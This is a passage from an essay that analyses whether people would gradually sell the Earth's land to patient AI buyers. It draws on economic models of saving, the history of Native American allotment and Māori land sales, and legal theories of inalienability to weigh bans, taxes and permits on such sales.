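A constant rate of sale is unrealistic, because owners differ. Suppose the owners of a tenth of the land would never sell, while everyone else sells 2 per cent a year. After 100 years people still own 22 per cent, and their share never drops below 10 per cent. But the owners who refuse to sell will die, and their families keep the land only if every later generation also refuses. If a fifth of the remaining land goes to heirs who sell in each generation, only 11 per cent of it is left after ten generations.

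### Ramsey's conjecture

If some owners are more patient than others, there is reason to expect land to keep moving to the most patient. The mathematician Frank Ramsey suggested in 1928 that the most patient people in an economy would eventually own all its capital. Robert Becker proved a version of this in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980). In *On Ramsey's conjecture*, Mitra and Sorger proved that the most patient households come to own all the capital within a finite time in a model where households can't borrow.

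People save when the interest rate is higher than the rate at which they discount the future, and run down their savings when it is lower. Suppose people discount at 4 per cent and AI owners at 2 per cent. While capital is scarce and earns 5 per cent, both save. As capital accumulates, each extra unit adds less to output and the return falls. Once it drops below 4 per cent, people start to spend their capital, but AI owners go on saving until the return reaches 2 per cent. At that rate only the AI owners are willing to hold any capital.

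The same would happen to land. If rents grow by 1 per cent a year, an AI buyer who discounts future income at 2 per cent a year will pay up to 100 times the current annual rent for a plot, and a person who discounts it at 4 per cent will sell for anything over about 33 times that rent.

The impatient households in Becker's model are not destitute, because they still earn wages. Those wages would protect them less if machines drove wages down as far as they fall in Korinek's model.

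People's share of wealth can shrink even if the return on wealth doesn't fall. Suppose nobody earns wages, everyone gets the same return, and each year people spend 4 per cent of their wealth while AI owners spend 2 per cent. If AI owners start with 1 per cent of all wealth, they have half of it after about 230 years. After another 230 years, people have only 1 per cent. If the return is 6 per cent, people's wealth grows by 2 per cent a year even as they lose the Earth, though they might find land harder and harder to afford.

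The French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because accumulating capital made labour relatively scarce, which raised wages and lowered returns. But they apply his argument to an economy in which machines do all the work, since accumulating capital no longer has this effect if robots can replace workers.

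Wages also let a family that loses its fortune today start saving again. After full automation, a child's wealth would depend almost entirely on how much the parents had per child and how much of it they passed on. Trammell and Patel think a family that spent its capital would have almost no way to rebuild it. They expect the world to end up belonging to those who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk, and can commit themselves and their heirs to keep saving and investing that way.

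AI owners might do well on most of these counts. Trammell and Patel note that it may be much easier to commit an AI system to a fixed policy than to commit a person to one. They also expect large investors to keep earning more than small ones, partly because only large investors can buy into young private companies. Earning an extra two percentage points on wealth widens the gap as quickly as spending two points less of it. But the owners in their essay are mostly human dynasties and charitable foundations. One reader objects in a comment that AIs are more likely to own the capital themselves, since new kinds of capital will appear quickly and AIs will know more about them than people do.

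### Limits to accumulation

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues that capital is unlikely to grow without limit. Unlimited growth requires the return on one more machine to stay above what savers demand, however many machines already exist. If savers want 3 per cent a year and better models make AI hardware lose 30 per cent of its value each year, a new machine has to earn over 33 per cent a year to be worth adding. Once land or energy runs short, returns could fall below that level, and accumulation would stop.

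That is a good reason to doubt that workers' share of income will fall to zero, but a much weaker reason to think people would keep their land. Becker's model already includes diminishing returns, which push the interest rate below the level at which impatient owners will hold on to their capital. Land also doesn't become obsolete, so a patient saver might well prefer buying fields to repeatedly replacing chips.

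Population growth is a better reason to think that less patient owners could keep something. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin (2025) add a steady inflow of new people who start with nothing. Because the newcomers need capital too, the return can stay high enough for less patient people to keep saving. Depending on the numbers, the economy settles either in Ramsey's outcome or in one where the less patient also own some capital. Public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can move it from Ramsey's outcome to the other one. If machines are the fastest-growing group, though, the newcomers might mostly be machines.

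### How patient would AI owners be?

Korinek and Stiglitz's worry about impatience assumes that machines would be more patient than people, but nobody knows whether they would be. An AI system that expects its developer to replace it next year has little use for rent 30 years from now, unless it wants its successors to pursue its goals. An AI-run firm with human shareholders may pay out its profits for them to spend. Competition could also force firms to chase quick returns and sell any land that didn't produce them.

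But Ramsey's result depends on the most patient owners, not the average one, so a small number of patient AI owners could be enough to produce it. Suppose nearly all AI owners spend as freely as people do, and the patient ones start with only a ten-thousandth of all wealth. At the spending rates used above, the patient ones would own half of everything after about 460 years instead of 230. The law or the economy could change in almost any way over that time, so I would not put much weight on either number.

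Some families, churches and universities may be as patient as any AI, and they would keep their share of the land while other human owners' shares shrank. Humans as a group could then keep a good deal of land, even if most individuals owned none.

### Heirs who value the land itself

The households in Becker's model want capital only for what it lets them consume. Many landowners don't think about their farms that way. An heir who loves a place may keep it for a return that no investor would accept, as the impatient owner with $7,000 of attachment did.

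That example assumed that the attachment grew as fast as rent. If it stays at $7,000 a year while rent rises by 3 per cent a year, it falls below two-thirds of the rent within two years, and the owner sells. If it stays at $20,000 a year, twice the initial rent, the owner sells after about 37 years. For a family to keep the land for centuries, the dollar value of its attachment has to keep rising. That is possible if the family is getting richer from other sources, but much less likely if the land is all it has.

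Parents can't count on their children to feel as they do about the land. Trammell and Patel cite research suggesting that around half of what people leave to their heirs is money they didn't live long enough to spend. An heir who has moved to a city may regard the farm as an investment, as the fund with 10,000 acres does.

Inheritance can also force a sale when only some of the heirs want one. Suppose a 71-acre farm, the size of Ida Huddleston's, passes to three children in equal shares, and one of them wants to keep it. At $6,000 an acre, that child has to pay the other two $284,000. At the developer's offer of $60,000 an acre, the child would owe them $2.84 million, more than the farm's income could cover.

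## How Native American and Māori land was lost through sale

In the nineteenth century, the governments of the United States and New Zealand converted much of the land that Native American and Māori communities held in common into titles that individuals could eventually sell. Within two or three generations, richer newcomers owned most of it. They took some by force but also bought a great deal legally, helped by debt, tax and inheritance.

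Native Americans and Māori both had rules against individuals selling land to outsiders, but individual titles took away the community's power to refuse a sale. According to ICT's *How US Allotment Policy Devastated Native Lands*, the Creek and Cherokee banned village leaders in the 1830s from selling land without the national council's permission, and executed some prominent leaders who did. The Waitangi Tribunal, a standing commission that investigates Māori claims against the New Zealand government, says Māori land could leave the descent group only through violence.

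### Allotment in the United States

Congress passed the General Allotment Act, also called the Dawes Act, in 1887. According to *Property Rights without Transfer Rights* (Dippel, Frye and Leonard, 2020), an alliance backed the act. It joined reformers, who thought private property would help Native Americans assimilate, with local politicians and speculators, who wanted the land for white settlers.

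Government agents surveyed a reservation and gave 160 acres to each head of household and 80 to each single adult or orphan. Nobody on an allotted reservation could opt out. Some people chose their own plots, often for the water or firewood nearby, and agents assigned plots to the others. The government could then declare the remaining land "surplus" and sell it to settlers. Congress decided how to spend the proceeds.

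The new owners could not sell yet. Under the U.S. Congress's *Act of February 8, 1887*, the United States held each allotment in trust for the owner or the owner's heirs for 25 years. The owner or heirs would then receive a fee title, which is full ownership with the right to sell.

The Burke Act of 1906 let the Secretary of the Interior end the trust early for any owner the government considered "competent". Dippel and Frye (2019), in *The Effect of Land Allotment on Native American Households*, describe this as an incentive to assimilate, and some people apparently responded by going to church and wearing "civilized dress". From the 1910s, officials also issued fee titles to people who had not asked for them. A fee title made the land saleable and taxable, so the county could sell the plot if its owner fell behind on the tax.

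Native Americans held about 138 million acres in 1887 and 48 million in 1934, according to figures that John Collier, the Commissioner of Indian Affairs, gave Congress in 1934. By the usual breakdown, about 60 million of the 90 million acres lost were "surplus" land. Another 27 million had been allotted to individuals, roughly two-thirds of all allotted land.

Most of the surplus sales were closer to forced sales than willing ones. Some tribes negotiated a price, but in 1903 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could dispose of tribal land without the tribes' consent. Willing sales by individuals therefore account for less than about 30 per cent of the total loss. The 27 million acres behind that figure also include plots that owners lost through unpaid tax, foreclosure and fraud.

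Some owners had good economic reasons to sell. In dry country, 160 acres was often too little for a farm, and many white settlers with plots that size failed too. For over 98 per cent of the plots in Dippel and colleagues' main sample, the average farm in the surrounding counties is now bigger than 160 acres. A rancher who combined several plots could earn more from the land than its owner could, as AI buyers might. But an owner who owed tax and had little cash might have sold to the same rancher at almost any price.

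### The plots that owners could not sell

In 1934 Congress ended allotment and indefinitely extended the trust on every plot whose owner had not yet received a fee title. Many reservations became a patchwork of plots that owners can sell freely and plots they still cannot sell without federal approval.

Dippel and colleagues used satellite images from 1974 to 2012 to compare about 26,000 fee plots with 42,000 trust plots. In 2012, crops covered 28 per cent of the average fee plot and 11 per cent of the average trust plot. Most of that gap arose because the fee plots had better soil and lay lower. Among plots in the same two-mile square, where soil and terrain hardly differed, the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to about 4.5. In the latest version of the study, fee plots have 35 per cent more land in cultivation than neighbouring trust plots and are 13 per cent more likely to be developed,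 which mostly means having buildings.

Even on similar land, the owners might have differed, because officials could have given fee titles to the best farmers first, and those farmers could have passed on their skills. To address this, Dippel and colleagues used the first owners' birth years. Children born later received their plots later, so they were less likely to have a fee title by 1934, whatever their abilities. This method gave an effect of about 0.5 standard deviations on an index of land use, up from 0.2 when comparing neighbours, so differences between families probably don't explain the result.

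Credit is part of the explanation, because a bank can't seize a trust plot when a loan goes bad and so has little reason to accept one as security. As more banks opened near reservations, development increased faster on fee plots than on trust plots. Fee plots are also easier to combine into larger farms. They were 4.8 percentage points more likely than trust plots to be part of a cultivated area spanning several plots, and the average for all plots was 31 per cent.

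Inheritance caused another problem. If Ida Huddleston's hypothetical heirs disagreed about a farm, one child could borrow money to buy out the others, but an heir to a trust plot could not. Few owners left wills, which the government did not allow until 1913, so all the children usually inherited equal shares in the whole plot. If each owner has three heirs, one owner becomes 81 after four generations. Dippel, Frye and Leonard (2019) note in *The Costs of ‘Tenancy in Common’* that the heirs must agree almost unanimously to change how they use the land.

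The average trust plot now has 13 owners. One 40-acre plot on the Lake Traverse reservation had 439 owners in 1987. A third of them received less than five cents a year in rent, and the largest shareholder received $82.85. Russ and Stratmann put the number of shared ownership claims across all reservations in the millions, in an abstract reproduced in Turtle Talk's *New Scholarship on Property Institutions and Income Dissipation in Indian Country* (2014).

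It is hard to tell how much of the lower land use comes from split ownership because the records are confidential. Dippel and colleagues looked instead at trust plots whose first owner had probably died by the mid-1930s, which gave ownership longer to split. The share of land under crops was only 0.6 percentage points lower on these plots than on other trust plots, a small part of the total gap. The real effect could be considerably larger, because an early death is a crude measure of how many people own a plot today.

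Dippel and colleagues estimate that a fee title would add $973 to $4,765 an acre to the value of trust land. That range uses the larger estimate of the effect on land use, 0.5, and doesn't subtract what owners would have to spend on buildings or equipment. With the 0.2 estimate, the range would be roughly $430 to $2,120.

A satellite image also can't show whether a wheat field belongs to the family that first received it or to someone who bought it from them. Individual owners had lost about two-thirds of allotted land by 1934, so outsiders presumably own many of the fee plots that now look productive. The trust made its beneficiaries poorer than they would have been as full owners, but they kept the land.

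A ban on selling to AI buyers should burden human owners less than the trust did. The trust prevented nearly all sales, but Korinek and Stiglitz's human reservation would only have to stop transfers to machines. Heirs could still buy each other out, and a farmer could still mortgage a field, although a bank would lend less against the field if it could resell only to people. Dippel and colleagues suggest a similar compromise for reservations, in which owners could sell freely within the tribe and the tribe would decide whether to allow sales to outsiders.

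### The Native Land Court in New Zealand

From 1840 to 1865, Māori could legally sell land only to the government, known as the Crown. The Crown bought about two-thirds of the country, including almost all of the South Island, according to Te Ara, New Zealand's official online encyclopedia. It also confiscated about 3.5 million acres of the North Island after the wars of the 1860s.

The Native Lands Act of 1862 would have let Māori sell to private buyers once a court had converted their customary rights into a certificate of title. War kept the Act from taking full effect, and Parliament replaced it in 1865. Under the new Act, the Native Land Court gave each block to ten or fewer people, however many had rights in it. Those named became its absolute owners, with no legal duty to anyone else. The court could have given large blocks to a whole tribe, but the Waitangi Tribunal knows of no case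 in which it did. The court's chief judge, Francis Fenton, thought the law was meant to end communal ownership.

Māori cooperated at first. They expected the ten owners, usually chiefs, to look after the land for their hapū, the kin group to which it belonged. But chiefs could sell their shares, and they often did, either to pay debts they had run up for the group or to get cash. The rest of the hapū had no legal way to stop them.

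Getting a title was expensive. The court considered only surveyed land, and the owners had to pay for the survey. Te Ara notes that hearings were often long, so owners also faced large bills for travel and lodging. A hapū could therefore be in debt before it had earned anything from its title. From 1882 owners also faced local property taxes. Tupu.nz's *History of Māori land* reports that these were much higher than those on similar European-owned land, and that local bodies could seize land if the owners didn't pay.

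In 1873 Parliament abolished the ten-owner rule and required the court to list every owner. This protected people whom the old rule had left out, but it gave each of them a share in the whole block and no piece of ground of their own to farm. The owners also had no organisation through which to manage the land together or borrow against it. The Tribunal concludes that individuals could do virtually nothing with their shares except sell them. Heirs under the American trust had almost the opposite problem, because they couldn't sell their shares. Māori shares also got smaller with every generation, because Fenton had ruled in 1867 that all children should inherit equally.

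Historians disagree about whether Parliament designed individual titles to transfer land to settlers, but the Tribunal thinks their effect was clear within ten years. In 1873 a Supreme Court judge compared the process to cutting the band around a bundle of sticks, so that one could snap each stick separately.

### Why Māori owners sold

Government agents bought shares in a block of Māori land from one owner at a time. When they had enough, they asked the court to partition the block and give the Crown its part. An owner who refused to sell could be left with an awkward remnant, possibly without a road. In the Taihape district, selling or leasing the part with road access usually left the Māori land behind it landlocked, according to NZ Herald's *Waitangi Tribunal findings*.

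That gave people a reason to sell before their co-owners did. Suppose a share is worth £12 to its owner if everyone keeps theirs, but only £6 if half the others sell, and the Crown offers £8. An owner who trusts the others will refuse, but one who expects them to sell will take the money, even though they would all be better off if nobody sold. Nobody knows how many sales happened for this reason, but Māori leaders spent decades asking for legal power to make decisions about land as a group, so they were clearly worried about individuals selling.

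The prices offered probably tempted few people who had a real choice. Boast's *Te tango whenua* describes sales at very low prices. The Crown often kept private bidders out and set the price itself. In 1905 Parliament made the government valuation the minimum price. Offers then rose substantially, so the Crown had presumably been paying less than its own valuers thought the land was worth.

Between 1870 and 1894, officials checked private purchases of Māori land for fraud, but not the Crown's purchases, which made up the great majority. In the 1880s, the minister responsible called the checks "perfunctory".

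The Waitangi Tribunal's acreages can be used to calculate the Māori share of the North Island, which covers about 28.1 million acres.

| Year | Māori land (million acres) | Share of the North Island | How Māori lost land since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 28.1 | 100% | |
| 1865 | 18.1 | 64% | Sales to the Crown, and confiscation |
| 1909 | 7.4 | 26% | Sales under the native land laws |
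| 1933 | 5.0 at most | 18% at most | Sales through official land boards |

The 1933 figure is an upper limit because it leaves out any sales that did not go through the boards. Between 1865 and 1909, Māori lost about 2 per cent of their remaining North Island land each year, twice the rate in the earlier example of gradual sales to AI buyers.

Confiscation accounts for about 15 per cent of the 23 million acres Māori had lost by 1933, so roughly 85 per cent was sold legally. But about 28 per cent went to the Crown before 1865, when nobody else could legally buy, and the Crown also bought most of what Māori sold afterwards. Many of the later sellers were in debt or had a share they could not use. There is no reliable estimate of how much land Māori would have sold at a fair price and without that pressure, but it must be far less than 85 per cent of the total.

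Many Māori leaders would have preferred to lease land rather than sell it. By 1909 Māori had leased out about 3 million acres, but they had effectively lost control of most of it. Leasing preserves a family's ownership only if the owners can set the terms and get the land back.

### Limits on sale that did not last

New Zealand repeatedly restricted sales and then relaxed or removed the restrictions. Between 1870 and 1886, the government made over 1.2 million acres in the North Island inalienable. In the 1890s, Parliament allowed the court to lift such a restriction if a third of the owners asked. The Native Land Act of 1909 cancelled all remaining restrictions, including those that tribal leaders had requested.

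In 1899, a national Māori political movement called Kotahitanga persuaded the Crown to stop buying Māori land. A law passed the next year provided for absolutely inalienable land for each Māori man, woman and child to live on, and set up land councils with elected Māori members. But the councils made land available for lease more slowly than settlers wanted. In 1905, after Kotahitanga had disbanded, the government abolished the councils and started buying land again.

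The 1909 Act was supposed to restore communal decisions through meetings of owners. A meeting needed only five owners, in person or by proxy, and a sale went through if those in favour held more shares than those against. Five people could therefore approve the sale of a block with hundreds of owners, although owners who voted against it could ask the court to separate out their shares. From 1913 the Crown could skip the meeting and buy from individuals again. Officials could also approve a sale that left someone landless if that person had a trade or another way to make a living.

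Parliament finally made keeping Māori land in Māori hands a central aim in 1993, but debt can still force a sale. *Ruling allows tribal land to be sold* (Ali, 2015) reports that the Māori Land Court changed the legal status of 70 sections at Matauri Bay so that a hapū group could sell them. Otherwise the group risked losing all 549 hectares of its land over a debt of several million dollars.

### Richer owners and AI buyers

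A Kentucky farmer dealing with an AI buyer would be in a much stronger position than most Māori or Native American owners were. The farmer can vote, hire a lawyer and borrow against the farm, and can probably get several companies to bid for it. A farmer who sold at ten times the farm price could buy another farm and keep most of the money. Māori sellers usually received too little even to develop the land they had kept. These histories are therefore weak evidence that people who sold to AI buyers would end up poor.

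The Native American and Māori sales are evidence about whether people would keep land that AI buyers wanted, because wealthy owners can also be afraid of being the last to sell, and their heirs may disagree about whether to keep a farm. Wealth also wouldn't guarantee that a ban on sales to AI buyers would last. New Zealand's government dropped its limits on sale when settlers wanted more land and the Māori movement that had resisted them was no longer a political force. A government that depended on AI firms for growth and tax revenue would have similar reasons to give way, especially if many landowners were eager to sell.

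## Whether losing land by willing sale is a harm

Landowners would have a serious argument against such a ban. An owner who could safely refuse an offer, but accepts because the money is worth more to them than the farm, doesn't look like a victim. If every sale is like that, it is hard to say who has been harmed, even if people end up owning almost none of the Earth.

### The case for free sale

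The argument rests on three claims: sellers prefer the money, buyers put the land to better use, and people may transfer what they justly own to anyone they like.

If sellers were free to refuse, they almost by definition preferred the money to the land. This doesn't apply to people forced to sell by debt.

The claim that buyers make better use of the land is less certain. A buyer may bid more only because it is more patient, and a buyer that could earn more from a field could also do so under a lease. The claim is therefore a stronger argument for letting AI systems use land than for letting them own it. Bids also depend on wealth. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, imagine neighbours who disagree about noise, and point out that what each would pay to get their way may depend on how rich they are. Selling land to the highest bidder is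 efficient only for a given division of wealth, and AI owners might start out with most of the wealth.

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a division of property is just if people first acquired things justly and then exchanged them willingly, however unequal the result. In his best-known example, a million fans each pay an extra 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends the season $250,000 richer. Nozick argued that nobody has grounds for complaint, because the fans chose to pay and everyone else still has what they had before. The same reasoning would apply if people sold the whole planet, one farm at a time, through willing sales.

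Nozick puts two limits on this. First, a title that goes back to theft is not just, so his theory gives little support to sales of land that New Zealand's government confiscated in the 1860s. Second, in a limit adapted from John Locke, nobody may take something out of common use if that leaves others worse off than if it had stayed unowned. Nozick applies this second limit to purchases too, reasoning that if nobody may seize all the drinkable water in the world, nobody may buy it all either.

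Land resembles water in this respect, but the limit might not stop AI buyers until very late. The limit applies most clearly to a single owner who corners the supply, whereas thousands of competing AI firms might own the Earth between them. The theory also compares people's position with life before private land, when people were poor. And an owner can satisfy the limit by compensating the people who lose out. Even complete AI ownership might therefore be allowed if the owners paid everyone a decent income.

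The weak point in the argument is its comparison of land sales to basketball ticket sales. A land sale can change what neighbours, tenants and descendants have, while ticket sales leave everyone else's property as it was.

### When each sale harms the other sellers

Suppose 100 households live around a valley, and each owns a house and a field. A buyer offers each household $1 million more than its field is worth to it. Every field sold becomes an industrial site, which costs each of the 100 households $15,000 in lost views, quiet and company. A household that sells bears only $15,000 of the cost of its own sale, so selling leaves it $985,000 better off whatever the others do. But each sale costs the 100 households $1.5 million in total, $500,000 more than the $1 million the seller gains on the price.

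| Fields sold | Each seller's gain or loss | Each refuser's loss | Total for the valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$985,000 | −$15,000 | −$500,000 |
| 50 | +$250,000 | −$750,000 | −$25 million |
| 99 | −$485,000 | −$1,485,000 | −$49.5 million |
| 100 | −$500,000 | no refusers | −$50 million |

If all 100 households in the valley sell, each receives $1 million and loses $1.5 million. Trusting the others doesn't remove the incentive to sell, because a household that is certain the other 99 will refuse still gains $985,000 by selling. Māori owners who feared that their co-owners would sell had a somewhat easier problem, because an owner who trusted the others did better by keeping the share.

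The result depends heavily on the $15,000 figure. If each sale cost each household only $8,000, they would all end up $200,000 better off by selling. Selling leaves them better off whenever the figure is below $10,000, and nobody has measured it for land that AI buyers might want.

A defender of free sale can reply that the households should make a binding agreement not to sell, since all of them would gain from it. But suppose 99 sign and one holds out. That household needs at least $985,000 to give up its sale, or about $9,950 from each of the others. They would be willing to pay, since the sale would cost them $15,000 each. Every household would then want to be the one that gets paid, and if enough of them hold out, there is no agreement.

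Calabresi and Melamed describe the same problem for a group that wants to sell. In their example, a thousand people own equal plots in Guidacres, and each values their plot at $8,000. The 100,000 residents of a nearby town would each pay $100 to turn the land into a park, a total of $10 million for land its owners value at $8 million. If half the owners hold out for $13,000, the total price rises to $10.5 million and the town gets no park. Even if the owners agree on $8 million, some residents may pretend not to want a park and hope that others will pay for it.

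A vote that binds everyone overcomes the problem of holdouts, although New Zealand's experience with meetings of five owners shows that the voting rules can go badly wrong. A hundred households can meet to make an agreement, but if each sale slightly harmed everyone alive, only governments could make it.

### Descendants

A child born in 2150 has no say in whether a great-grandparent sells the farm. The usual reply is that the child inherits the proceeds, which may be worth more than the farm, but this depends on how much of the money the family saves.

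Parents are already free to spend their savings on holidays, and few people think the law should stop them. But people can rebuild savings if work still pays, and they can't make more land. A woman whose parents sold their farm can buy one from another family, unless nearly every family has sold. Then she has to buy from AI owners, who may be patient enough never to sell.

Complaints like hers raise a philosophical puzzle. Selling most of the Earth would change where people lived, whom they met and when they had children, so the people alive in 200 years would mostly be different individuals from those who would otherwise have been born. They could not say that the sales had made them worse off, because without the sales they would not exist. Derek Parfit named this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He still thought an outcome was worse if the people who will exist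 have worse lives than an equal number who could have existed instead, even though it is worse for no particular person.

A ban on sale would also bind later generations without asking them, but they could repeal it. They could reverse a sale only if the buyer agreed. Nobody knows how much people will want land in a century, which is a reason to prefer arrangements that later generations could undo.

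*Malthusian Competition (not as bad as it seems)*, a forum post, proposes payment instead. It argues that competition from AI will make people richer as long as trade is voluntary and AI systems respect property rights, but it would treat the future as a commons that belongs to all of humanity. An AI system would have to pay to use up part of it, under something like a land value tax. The payments would help descendants only if people saved a good part of them. A government that spent the money on today's pensions would leave descendants in much the same position as a family that sold its farm and spent the proceeds.

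### People without land

People who own no land receive nothing when their neighbours sell, and they may face much higher rents, like the landless workers in Korinek's model.

The reply is that a ban on sales would not help tenants, because machines that could not buy land would bid for leases instead. Also, when a tenant pays $500 more a month, the landlord gains $500, whereas each sale in the valley left the households as a group $500,000 poorer.

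This is right about tenants, but a ban would help some people who hope to buy. Suppose a plot rents for $10,000 a year and the rent grows by 3 per cent annually. An AI buyer who discounts the future at 4 per cent would pay $1 million for it, while a person who discounts at 6 per cent would pay about $333,000. If only people could buy, the price might fall to $333,000. The current owner would lose $667,000, and the next human owner would save the same amount. A family with good savings would benefit, but one with none still couldn't buy. A tax on land rent could help both families.

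Calabresi and Melamed warn that any ban on sale makes some group richer, and that this gain may be the real motive for a ban defended on high-minded grounds. People who already planned to buy farms would have a selfish reason to support a ban on AI buyers.

### Standing and security

Land may also provide things that money can't replace. Herbert Spencer argued in *Social Statics* (1851) that if private owners held all the Earth's surface, everyone else could live on it only with their permission, and the owners could lawfully expel them from the planet. A tenant whose lease is ended can normally look for another landlord. If AI buyers owned all the land, tenants would depend on enough of them remaining willing to rent to people.

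People could sell a great deal of private land and still decide what happened on it, however, as long as they controlled their governments. Governments can tax, zone and compulsorily purchase a company's land, and farmers can't sell the public roads and parks. But people might find it harder to keep control of their governments. A county that got nearly all its tax from three AI firms would hesitate to refuse their requests. In a related objection to the Chamberlain example, the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that the fans should consider how much power they are giving Chamberlain, as well as whether the game is worth 25 cents.

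The argument that land provides physical security is weaker. A few acres with a well could keep a family alive if its bank failed or its shares became worthless. But the same legal system protects the family's ownership of both the land and the shares, and anyone powerful enough to cancel its ownership of the shares could probably do the same to the land. Land is more useful against lesser troubles, such as inflation or a stock-market crash.

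Political standing also differs from views and quiet because it need not decline steadily with each sale. Selling the first tenth of the land might hardly change politics, but selling the last tenth might change it a great deal.

### Three ways to protect an owner

Legal scholars have studied when the law should forbid an owner to sell. Calabresi and Melamed distinguish three kinds of rule. Under a property rule, anyone who wants a thing has to buy it at a price the owner accepts. Under a liability rule, someone can take it without the owner's consent by paying a price set by the state. Under an inalienability rule, the owner can't sell it.

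The same acre can come under more than one of these rules. A property rule let Ida Huddleston refuse the data-centre developer, but her daughter feared eminent domain, which is a liability rule. Native American trust plots are nearly inalienable.

One reason Calabresi and Melamed give for inalienability is harm to third parties. In their example, a landowner wants to sell to a polluter, and the neighbours are too numerous to organise a payment to stop the sale. The state could tax the sale by the amount of the harm. In the valley, the tax would be $1.485 million, which is what one sale costs the other 99 households. Nobody would then accept a premium of $1 million, but a buyer who offered $2 million would still get the field. The state could use the tax to compensate the neighbours.

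A ban is easier to administer than a tax, because nobody has to estimate the harm from each sale. Calabresi and Melamed prefer a ban when the harm is clearly so large that no buyer would pay the tax. That isn't clear for land sales to AI buyers. If the harm in the valley were $8,000 per household, a ban would deprive each household of a $200,000 gain, while a correctly set tax would let the sales go ahead. The harm that sellers do to one another therefore supports a tax better than a ban. Since the machinery does the same damage whoever owns it, the tax should also apply to data centres that people own.

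Calabresi and Melamed also discuss people who restrict themselves in advance, as Ulysses did by having himself tied to the mast. All 100 households in the valley could sensibly vote to ban sales and still intend to sell if the vote failed. Other people might support a ban because they hate the idea of machines owning the Earth, even if the sales never affect them. Calabresi and Melamed call this kind of harm a moralism. They count it as real, but think nobody can put an acceptable price on it, so the state has to either ignore it or forbid the sale.

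### Harm to others and the sale of votes

Richard Epstein, in *Why Restrain Alienation?* (1985), accepts far fewer reasons for restraining sales. He would do so only to prevent harm to others that the law can't easily control more directly. One example is selling a gun to someone likely to misuse it. Another is selling a shared resource, such as a river's water, that separate owners would run down if each could sell as much as they liked.

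The valley's peace and quiet might count as a shared resource of this kind. Tenants' higher rents would not, because being outbid isn't the sort of harm Epstein has in mind. Distress at the thought of machines owning meadows presumably wouldn't count either. Under Epstein's approach, it is better for a county to regulate noise and heat directly, where it can, and leave owners free to sell. The approach would support a ban if AI owners were likely to become too powerful to regulate once they held enough land, because direct regulation would have failed by then.

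Susan Rose-Ackerman's *Inalienability and the Theory of Property Rights* (1985) accepts bans on sale in more cases. She treats them as a second-best remedy for harms to third parties, poor information and coordination failures, to be used when a more direct remedy would cost too much. In the valley, that would mean trying a tax or a binding vote first. But she also accepts bans that serve certain distributive goals or that a democracy needs to work properly.

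The sale of votes shows why a democracy might need to limit willing sales. In a town of 10,001 voters, someone could buy 5,001 votes at $100 each and control the town's budget for about $500,000. Each seller could correctly reason that a single vote would hardly ever decide anything. Land sales could similarly weaken people's political standing, even if no single family's sale made a noticeable difference. But a farm, unlike a vote, is worth a lot to its owner apart from politics, and people could sell many farms before their standing was in danger. The comparison with votes therefore supports a limit on the total amount of land sold more than a ban on every sale.

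Rose-Ackerman also separates sales from gifts, since the law can forbid one and allow the other. American law lets people donate a kidney but not sell one. Banning only sales of land would not protect people's share of the Earth, because leaving a farm to an AI companion in a will would shrink that share as much as selling it would.

### Land as part of a person

The legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin (1982) starts with the owner instead of third parties. In *Property and Personhood*, she distinguishes property bound up with who someone is from property that money can replace. An insurance payment makes up for a wedding ring stolen from a jeweller, but not for one stolen from its wearer. A family home can be personal in this way, while the same land is replaceable if a developer owns it. Strong feelings alone don't justify special protection, and Radin would not give it to a tycoon who needed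 a vast empire to feel complete.

On this view, Huddleston had a stronger claim to her farm than an investment fund has to its 10,000 acres. But that is mainly a reason to protect her from being forced out. It doesn't explain why the law should stop her from selling if she changes her mind.

*Market-Inalienability* (Radin 1987) considers whether letting some people sell a thing might spoil it for everyone else. If babies were sold openly, parents might find it hard not to think about what their own child would sell for. Radin takes this concern seriously for babies, but notes that many people value their homes for reasons other than money even though homes have a market price. The argument therefore does little to support a ban on selling land.

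A ban on sales can also hurt the people it is meant to protect, a problem Radin calls a double bind. A ban would have left the Kilitis, the Pennsylvania hog farmers, with their farm and their debts. Radin's later essay *From Babyselling to Boilerplate* considers the view that some sales are wrong because they are "desperate exchanges". Even if that view is right, banning such a sale doesn't make the seller any less desperate.

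Radin suggests a compromise called incomplete commodification, in which the law allows a sale but restricts the market around it. For example, Radin would decriminalise prostitution but prohibit pimping and recruitment. A similar law for farmland could require buyers to identify themselves and to give sellers longer than the five days the Grossers, the Kentucky cattle farmers, had to answer.

In *Invaluable Goods*, a review of one of Radin's later books, the economist Kenneth Arrow doubted that the state is clearly better than individuals at deciding which goods are too personal to sell. His doubt seems right for farms. Huddleston and the Kilitis made opposite choices, and a legislature would have had no good way to tell which of them should be free to sell.

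### Limits short of a full ban

None of the four objections makes a good case for banning every sale to AI buyers. The effects on fellow sellers and on landless people are better reasons for taxes than for a ban. Concern for descendants supports saving the proceeds and keeping sales reversible. Political standing is the best reason for a ban, but it supports only a partial one unless even small AI holdings would be dangerous or governments could not be trusted to enforce a limit once they had allowed some sales. New Zealand's record makes the worry about governments reasonable.

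A partial ban could guarantee people a tenth of all land and leave the rest open to sale. If people sold 1 per cent of their remaining land each year, they would reach the limit in about 230 years. But owners would rush to sell as the limit approached. At the earlier prices, an owner who sold before then would get $1 million for a plot, while one who waited too long would get $333,000.

Tradable permits could reduce the rush. Suppose every sale to an AI buyer required a permit, and the government gave every citizen the same number of permits. An owner who wanted to sell would have to buy permits from other people, for as much as $667,000 a plot. Much of the gain from AI buyers' high bids would then go to people who owned no land.

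The law could keep sales reversible by giving sellers a right to change their minds. In *Limited Inalienability Rules*, Porat and Sugarman (2019) propose a rule under which an owner may sell something but can later return the money and take it back without penalty. The owner can't waive this right. Their main example is a surrogate mother, who could charge a fee but later decide to keep the baby. They expect that the couple hiring her would explain the arrangement carefully and pay her generously to make her less likely to back out.

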